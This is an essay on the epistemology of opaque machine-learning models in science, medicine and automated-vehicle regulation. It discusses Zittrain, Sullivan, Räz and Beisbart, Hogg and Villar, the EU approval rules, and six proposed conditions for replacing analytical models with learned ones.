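The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain compares using unexplained answers to borrowing money, and he calls the missing explanation intellectual debt. Drugs are one example, because patients can benefit from them before anyone knows how they work. Chemists made aspirin in 1897, but nobody could explain how it worked for most of the twentieth century. The leaflet for modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, states that its mechanism is unknown. Zittrain thinks machine learning spreads this practice from drug discovery to almost every field.

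His argument runs roughly like this:

1. A learned model gives answers without a theory of why they are right.
2. Without a theory, people get no warning of where the answers will stop being right.
3. Other systems come to depend on those answers, and nobody is in charge of the combination.
4. So every unexplained answer in use adds to a risk that society takes on now and may have to pay for later.

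For the second step, he describes how students at MIT altered a photograph of a cat so slightly that people saw no difference, yet Google's image network classified it as guacamole with complete confidence. A classifier based on a theory of what makes something a cat, including features such as whiskers and ears, would be harder to fool, or would at least fail in ways people could anticipate.

His best example of the third step involves no machine learning. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen found two sellers on Amazon asking $1.7 million and $2.1 million for an ordinary used book about flies. Each day the first seller set its price at 0.9983 times the second's, and the second set its price at 1.27059 times the first's. Together, these rules raise both prices by about 27 percent a day, so a $100 book passes $1.7 million in six weeks. Each rule makes sense alone, because the first seller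 wanted to be slightly cheaper, and the second probably did not own the book and meant to buy it from the first if anyone ordered.

Opacity is only part of the problem, since the example shows that simple, readable rules can also interact badly. But Eisen needed only some division to work out both rules. If two neural networks had set the prices, he would have seen them rise without being able to say why. The number of possible interactions also grows faster than the number of systems. Ten systems form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950.

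Zittrain also worries about who will look for explanations. Companies hold most of the data and may be content with answers that work. If public funding rewards such answers too, academics will have less reason to look for theories.

He says it would be pedantic to refuse a life-saving drug because nobody knows how it works, and he does not conclude that people should stop relying on unexplained answers. He proposes keeping track of where unexplained models are in use, and having companies deposit widely used datasets and algorithms with academic institutions. Researchers could then see which explanations are most urgently needed.

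### Testing a model like a drug

The philosopher Alex John London is more permissive, arguing from the history of medicine that tested accuracy can be enough to justify using an opaque model. Doctors have long relied on treatments whose mechanism was unknown, and they were right to do so when there was good evidence that the treatments worked. It would be inconsistent to require an explanation of how an accurate model works but not of how a drug works.

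The comparison with drugs is a good one, but it supports a more demanding test than most models have passed. A randomised trial measures the effect of using a drug by comparing patients who are given it with patients who are not. Accuracy on held-out records measures how well a model predicts under the care that patients already receive. The asthma rule in the pneumonia models did well by that measure and could still have harmed patients. The equivalent of a drug trial would let some doctors use the model and not others, then compare what happens to their patients.

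A drug also stays the same molecule from year to year, but a hospital may retrain its model or change its treatments so that the old records no longer apply. Either change weakens the evidence from an earlier trial.

Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma defend opaque medical models on more general grounds. They are reliabilists, who hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gives true results. Most people trust a thermometer this way, without knowing how it works. On this view, nobody needs to follow every step of a computation if there is good evidence that the whole process is reliable.

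It is hard to say which cases a model's reliability covers. Suppose a model is right for 98 percent of typical patients, who make up 95 percent of the total, and for 60 percent of the rest, who belong to an unusual group. Its overall accuracy is 96 percent. A doctor would be wrong to rely on that figure for a patient from the unusual group, but will not know this unless somebody has tested the group separately. The network for the bedroom in Dübendorf had the same weakness.

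A reliabilist can answer that this calls for finer testing rather than transparency. That is true when people know which groups to test. The pneumonia researchers did not know, so they rejected their neural network.

### Opacity or missing evidence

London, Durán and Jongsma defend relying on a model's answers. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan goes further and defends using an opaque model to understand the world. She argues that the main obstacle is link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to what it models, rather than opacity.

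Sullivan's first premise is that people can often ignore how a program carries out its task. To calculate the factorial of 5 (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120), one program might keep a running product as it counts, and another might work out the factorial of 4 first and multiply it by 5. A climate scientist whose model uses factorials does not need to know which method the program uses. Sullivan calls this kind of gap in knowledge an implementation black box.

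Her second premise is that even a completely transparent model explains nothing without evidence. The economist Thomas Schelling modelled segregation with only a board and two kinds of coin. A coin moves to the nearest free square if more than 70 percent of its neighbours are of the other kind. This continues until no coin has to move, and the board ends up segregated, even though the rule lets a coin stay where it is in the minority.

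Anyone can follow Schelling's rule, but at first it showed only how segregation *could* arise without racist institutions. Sullivan calls this a how-possibly explanation. Many years later, researchers tested the model against real neighbourhoods and found limited evidence that the preferences it assumes are one actual cause of segregation. Their work added evidence linking the model to cities without making the model any more transparent.

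Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart reply that a neural network is not like a factorial program. With factorials, the scientist knows exactly which function the program computes and is ignorant only of the method. Take a network that reads handwritten digits in black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels. There are two functions the scientist might claim to know:

- The correct function gives the right digit for every image. People know it only for the images someone has labelled, which in the standard dataset is 70,000 out of about 10²³⁶ possible ones.
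- The learned function gives whatever the network outputs. People know it only by running the network, and they sometimes cannot predict how a small change to an image will affect the answer.

Schelling's model differs from a network in a similar way. He chose its rules, so he could reason about what they would do, whereas a network's rules come from training.

Sullivan also argues that saliency maps provide enough general knowledge about a network. Räz and Beisbart object that each map concerns a single image. Some popular methods for producing these maps also fail a basic check, because the maps don't change as they should when researchers scramble the network or its training data.

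They accept that an opaque model can provide understanding in a weak sense, for example by predicting well or suggesting what to investigate next, but they deny that it can provide explanatory understanding, or knowledge of why something happens, unless people gain more insight into the model.

The orbit experiments support them on this point. The transformer's almost perfect predictions left very little doubt about the link between its outputs and the orbits, but nobody learned about gravity from them. Sullivan is also right, because Schelling's rule was perfectly clear and still explained no actual city. An explanation seems to need both a clear model and good evidence linking it to what it is meant to explain.

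Sullivan has since moved closer to her critics, at least in emphasis. In *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, she says that most learned models provide only how-possibly explanations, meaning that they suggest causes that other research has to confirm. She discusses the pneumonia network as one that found a real pattern, but the wrong one for its purpose. Räz and Beisbart have little reason to object to using networks to suggest hypotheses, because the explanation then comes from the later research.

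### Higher stakes

How much evidence is enough depends partly on what a mistake would cost. Philosophers call this problem inductive risk. A simple calculation shows how it works. Suppose that acting on a model brings a gain G if the model is right and a loss L if it is wrong, and p is the probability that it is right. Acting is worthwhile on average only if

$$p > \frac{L}{L+G}$$

p has to be above 50 percent if the loss is as large as the gain, and above 99 percent if the loss is 99 times as large.

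In *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan applies this idea to two image networks that researchers built in much the same way. One distinguishes melanoma from harmless moles. Doctors already have good evidence that a mole's appearance matters, because it is the main thing they use to identify melanoma. The other network is meant to identify people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces, and its developers presented it as support for a theory about hormones. The link between faces and sexual orientation is scientifically controversial. People have used similar claims about faces to justify racism and eugenics, and gay people face discrimination in much of the world.

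The two networks are about equally opaque, but Sullivan demands far more independent evidence for the second before anyone accepts what it seems to show. The same demand applies to the data. In a study of racial bias in American police stops, the records gave each driver's race as the officer perceived it. The researchers thought labels from driver's licence photographs might contain fewer errors. If the study wrongly found no bias, governments might fail to act, so the choice of label is not purely technical.

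To learn anything from a network, a scientist has to extract statements such as "without this dark patch, the network would not have called the mole a melanoma". Those statements have to be true of the network before anyone can ask whether they are true of moles. Sullivan also concludes that the greater the possible harm, the more transparency scientists need about such inferences.

London or a reliabilist could accept the first conclusion and reject the second. They might say that high stakes call for more testing, and that a patient with a dangerous disease has the most to lose from choosing a readable model over a more accurate one. Methods meant to make networks transparent also often disagree with each other. But more testing helps only if the new tests can reveal errors that the old ones missed. Another ten thousand pneumonia records from the same hospitals would have confirmed the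 asthma rule. Sullivan's demand for transparency is therefore most convincing where people can test a model only on past data but intend to use it to change future outcomes.

### What scientists want from a model

Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, argues that opacity harms some scientific aims and not others. In cancer genetics, his example, biologists explain a cancer by describing a mechanism, that is, which genes and proteins are involved and how they interact. A good neural network uses so many inputs that nobody can match its parts to the parts of such a mechanism, so it cannot provide the explanation.

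Biologists also want to sort tumours into types, and for this purpose the network's opacity hardly matters, because they can check its types against clinical and laboratory measurements. Ratti concludes that scientists keep meaningful control over the network in this second case, because they can judge it by the standards of their field. They also choose the data, the measure of success and the balance between different kinds of error.

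But Ratti also warns that laboratories that adopt networks will tend to take up questions of classification, because networks are good at classifying and bad at explaining. Researchers may then do less explanatory work without having decided to. This is close to Zittrain's worry about research, except that the pressure comes from the tool rather than from companies or funding. Ratti bases his argument on how the tools work, not on a count of what biologists do. The fall in regression's share of papers in the health and life sciences fits his account but has other possible causes.

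*Is machine learning good or bad for the natural sciences?* (Hogg and Villar, 2024) concludes that it is both. In machine learning, a model is good if it predicts held-out data, but natural scientists want to know about what produces the data, such as forces or the interior of the Sun. Edwin Hubble and Milton Humason's discovery that the universe is expanding mattered because of what it revealed about the universe's age and history, and a network that merely predicted the same measurements would have attracted little interest.

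They advise using machine learning for the parts of a project that have to work but that nobody needs to understand. Cosmologists who map the faint radiation left over from the early universe have to remove the glow of the Milky Way in front of it. They don't need to know what produces the glow, only that they have removed it. A flexible network can even make the result more conservative. It can fit many forms of foreground and instrument fault, so a signal that it can't fit as either is more likely to be real.

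Hogg and Villar think two common uses of learned models are harmful. The first is training a network to imitate a slow simulation. Two teams might both analyse their data with such an imitation, and one might get the expected answer while the other gets an answer that would overturn accepted physics. Repeating either analysis with the original simulation would take an enormous amount of computing, so only the surprising result gets checked. Errors that agree with expectations therefore survive, which is confirmation bias.

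Gambhir and colleagues were more willing to accept such imitations, provided that physicists establish where they are valid. Hogg and Villar doubt that anyone can fully establish this in cosmology, where a simulation can start from too many different conditions to test them all. Recomputing a random sample of results, whether or not they were surprising, would probably reduce the bias, but it would also use up much of the computing time the imitation was meant to save.

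The other harmful use is to let a network label a large catalogue and then study the labels as a group. Suppose a network estimates the ages of stars. Each estimate has a random error of typical size σ, and all the estimates share a small bias b. The typical error in the average age of N stars is then

$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{N}}$$

If the random error σ is 1 billion years and the bias b is 0.1 billion, the bias hardly affects the estimate for a single star. Averaging over 10,000 stars reduces the random error to 0.01 billion years but leaves the bias at 0.1 billion, ten times as large. Such biases are normal, because a trained network's estimates tend towards values that were common in its training data. The star labels might therefore pass every test on individual stars and still lead to a wrong conclusion about the galaxy.

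### Approving a car that nobody programmed

Lawmakers must act before philosophers agree, because companies already want to sell vehicles that depend on learned models. Earlier self-driving cars used some machine learning but relied on detailed maps and hand-written rules for each situation. Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026) describes the move to end-to-end systems, in which a network turns sensor data more or less directly into driving decisions. Tesla made the change a few years ago, and the British company Wayve is selling such a system to carmakers.

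Wayve's engineers argue that nobody can write rules for every strange situation, so a rule-based driving system becomes "brittle" in unexpected ones. Waymo, which runs robotaxis in about a dozen cities, also uses an end-to-end network but keeps its rules and maps because it thinks the network alone cannot guarantee safety at scale. Nissan plans to put Wayve's system in a van. Nissan's technology chief calls the system the most advanced, but finds it "difficult to peer into it and see how it makes decisions".

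Aviation authorities have struggled to fit trained networks into their usual approval process. For fully automated vehicles, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) instead focuses on where the vehicle may drive, how the whole vehicle behaves, and what happens after it goes on sale.

The original rules cover vehicles that stay within a predefined area, drive a fixed route between two places, or park themselves. The manufacturer must state the conditions the vehicle can handle, such as rain, fog, darkness and types of road. The vehicle must detect when it is reaching those limits or when a part has failed, then warn others and stop in the safest place available.

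The behaviour tests include some precise requirements. If a slower car cuts in front, the automated vehicle must avoid a collision whenever the time left before impact is at least

$$\frac{v}{2\beta} + \rho + \frac{\tau}{2}$$

where v is the difference in speed. For a vehicle whose passengers all wear seat belts, the braking strength β is 6 metres per second squared, the reaction time ρ is 0.1 seconds, and the brakes take τ = 0.3 seconds to reach full strength. If the other car is 30 km/h slower, the limit is 0.94 seconds, or a gap of about 8 metres. The requirement applies only if the other car was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

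Because the engineers who wrote this test used the physics of braking, they can say what a competent driver should manage, even if nobody can say how the network manages it. They still use the analytical model, but to evaluate the network rather than to drive the car.

Inspectors also test the vehicle on a track and in traffic, simulate faults in its components, and spot-check the manufacturer's safety analysis. The manufacturer has to provide some information about the inside of the system, such as a description of how each input affects the vehicle's behaviour. This is straightforward for a hand-written program, but the description will probably be very general for a network that takes in millions of pixels.

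Overall, the vehicle must be no more dangerous than human driving in comparable conditions. The regulation suggests a limit of one death per ten million hours of operation. No manufacturer can demonstrate such a low rate on a test track. If the true rate is r deaths per hour, the chance of no deaths in n hours is e^(−rn). To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below the limit, a company would need about 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles driving ten hours a day would take five and a half years to accumulate those hours.

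The third part of the approach is therefore to monitor the vehicles after approval. Manufacturers must report serious accidents without delay and certain other safety problems within a month. They must also report each year on whether the vehicles are as safe in traffic as they were during approval.

European law also limited each type of fully automated vehicle to 1,500 registrations a year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifts this limit first for cars that park themselves, the use in which speeds are lowest and surroundings are easiest to describe. These cars may drive at no more than 30 km/h and must avoid hitting anything in their path, however suddenly it appears. According to the tracking service GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a United Nations forum adopted its own rules in June 2026 for approving automated driving systems in vehicles from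 cars to buses and lorries.

### The public as test subjects

Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, objects that the European approach never resolves the uncertainty during approval. It limits where the vehicles drive, tests what they do instead of how they do it, and leaves the remaining questions to be answered on the road. He argues that testing and use then become the same thing, which makes the public subjects in an endless experiment.

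The best defence of the approach is that, as calculated above, deaths are so rare per hour of driving that any system, readable or not, would need years in traffic to prove that it is as safe as people are. A ban until then would be permanent, because the evidence can come only from the road. It could also lead to more deaths, if the vehicles turn out to be safer than human drivers. Similarly, some side effects of drugs are too rare to show up in a trial, and doctors discover them only once the drug is on sale.

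But patients in a drug trial have agreed to take part, and a patient who takes a new drug expects to benefit from it. A cyclist next to a robotaxi has not agreed to take part and expects no benefit. Readable code would not solve this problem, because a car with hand-written rules would need the same 30 million hours. Readable code would help after an accident, when investigators could look for the rule that caused the accident and check where else that rule applied.

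The limit on registrations reduces the number of people exposed, which also slows the collection of evidence. Reports of minor collisions and emergency stops partly make up for this, because such events are much more common than deaths.

The approach also depends on authorities using the reports. Avenoso (2026), in *Europe is driving blind into the era of assisted driving*, says that Europe's safety monitoring has not kept up with the software in cars. He runs the European Transport Safety Council, a campaigning organisation, and is writing about systems that assist a human driver, which come under different rules. If he is right, it is still a bad sign for a scheme that relies so heavily on monitoring vehicles after sale, because an experiment on the public is much harder to defend if nobody reads the results.

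### Six conditions

These arguments suggest six conditions under which it is reasonable to replace an analytical model with a learned one. A model does not have to meet every condition fully, since a strong case on one can make up for a weak case on another. Each condition also has opponents.

1. People can check the outputs without relying on the model. A weather forecast meets this condition within days. A reliabilist would say that a process with a good enough record does not need a separate check on each result. Hogg and Villar would want the condition made stricter, so that people check the results they expected as well as the ones that surprised them.

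2. Errors are easy to notice and cheap to put right. This follows from Sullivan's argument about stakes. London could object that it would rule out much of medicine, where doctors accept treatments that sometimes kill because they save more people than they harm. For him, the benefits matter as much as the cost of errors.

3. The model stays within the range of conditions in which people have tested it. European law enforces this for cars. Wayve's engineers would dispute it, because they think coping with situations that nobody foresaw is exactly what a learned system does better than rules. Their claim may be true, but it is difficult to test, since a situation that someone has written a test for is no longer unforeseen.

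4. A fallback remains in case the model fails. For a car this can be as simple as stopping. Stockfish's developers would say that a fallback also has costs, because someone has to maintain it, and they deleted theirs when it no longer earned its place. A bad move loses a game of chess, so they could afford to.

5. No readable model does as well. Rudin would make this a legal requirement for some high-stakes decisions. Breiman would put accuracy first. In practice they would often disagree about how long to search for a readable model before giving up, and about how small a difference in accuracy counts as none.

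6. The aim is to predict or classify, not to explain. Ratti supplies the argument for this, and Räz and Beisbart would agree that explanation needs more insight into the model. Sullivan would call the condition too strict, because an opaque model can contribute to an explanation if there is enough outside evidence. Zittrain would call it too lenient. If every user of a model is satisfied with prediction, nobody has a reason to look for the theory, and the debt stays unpaid.
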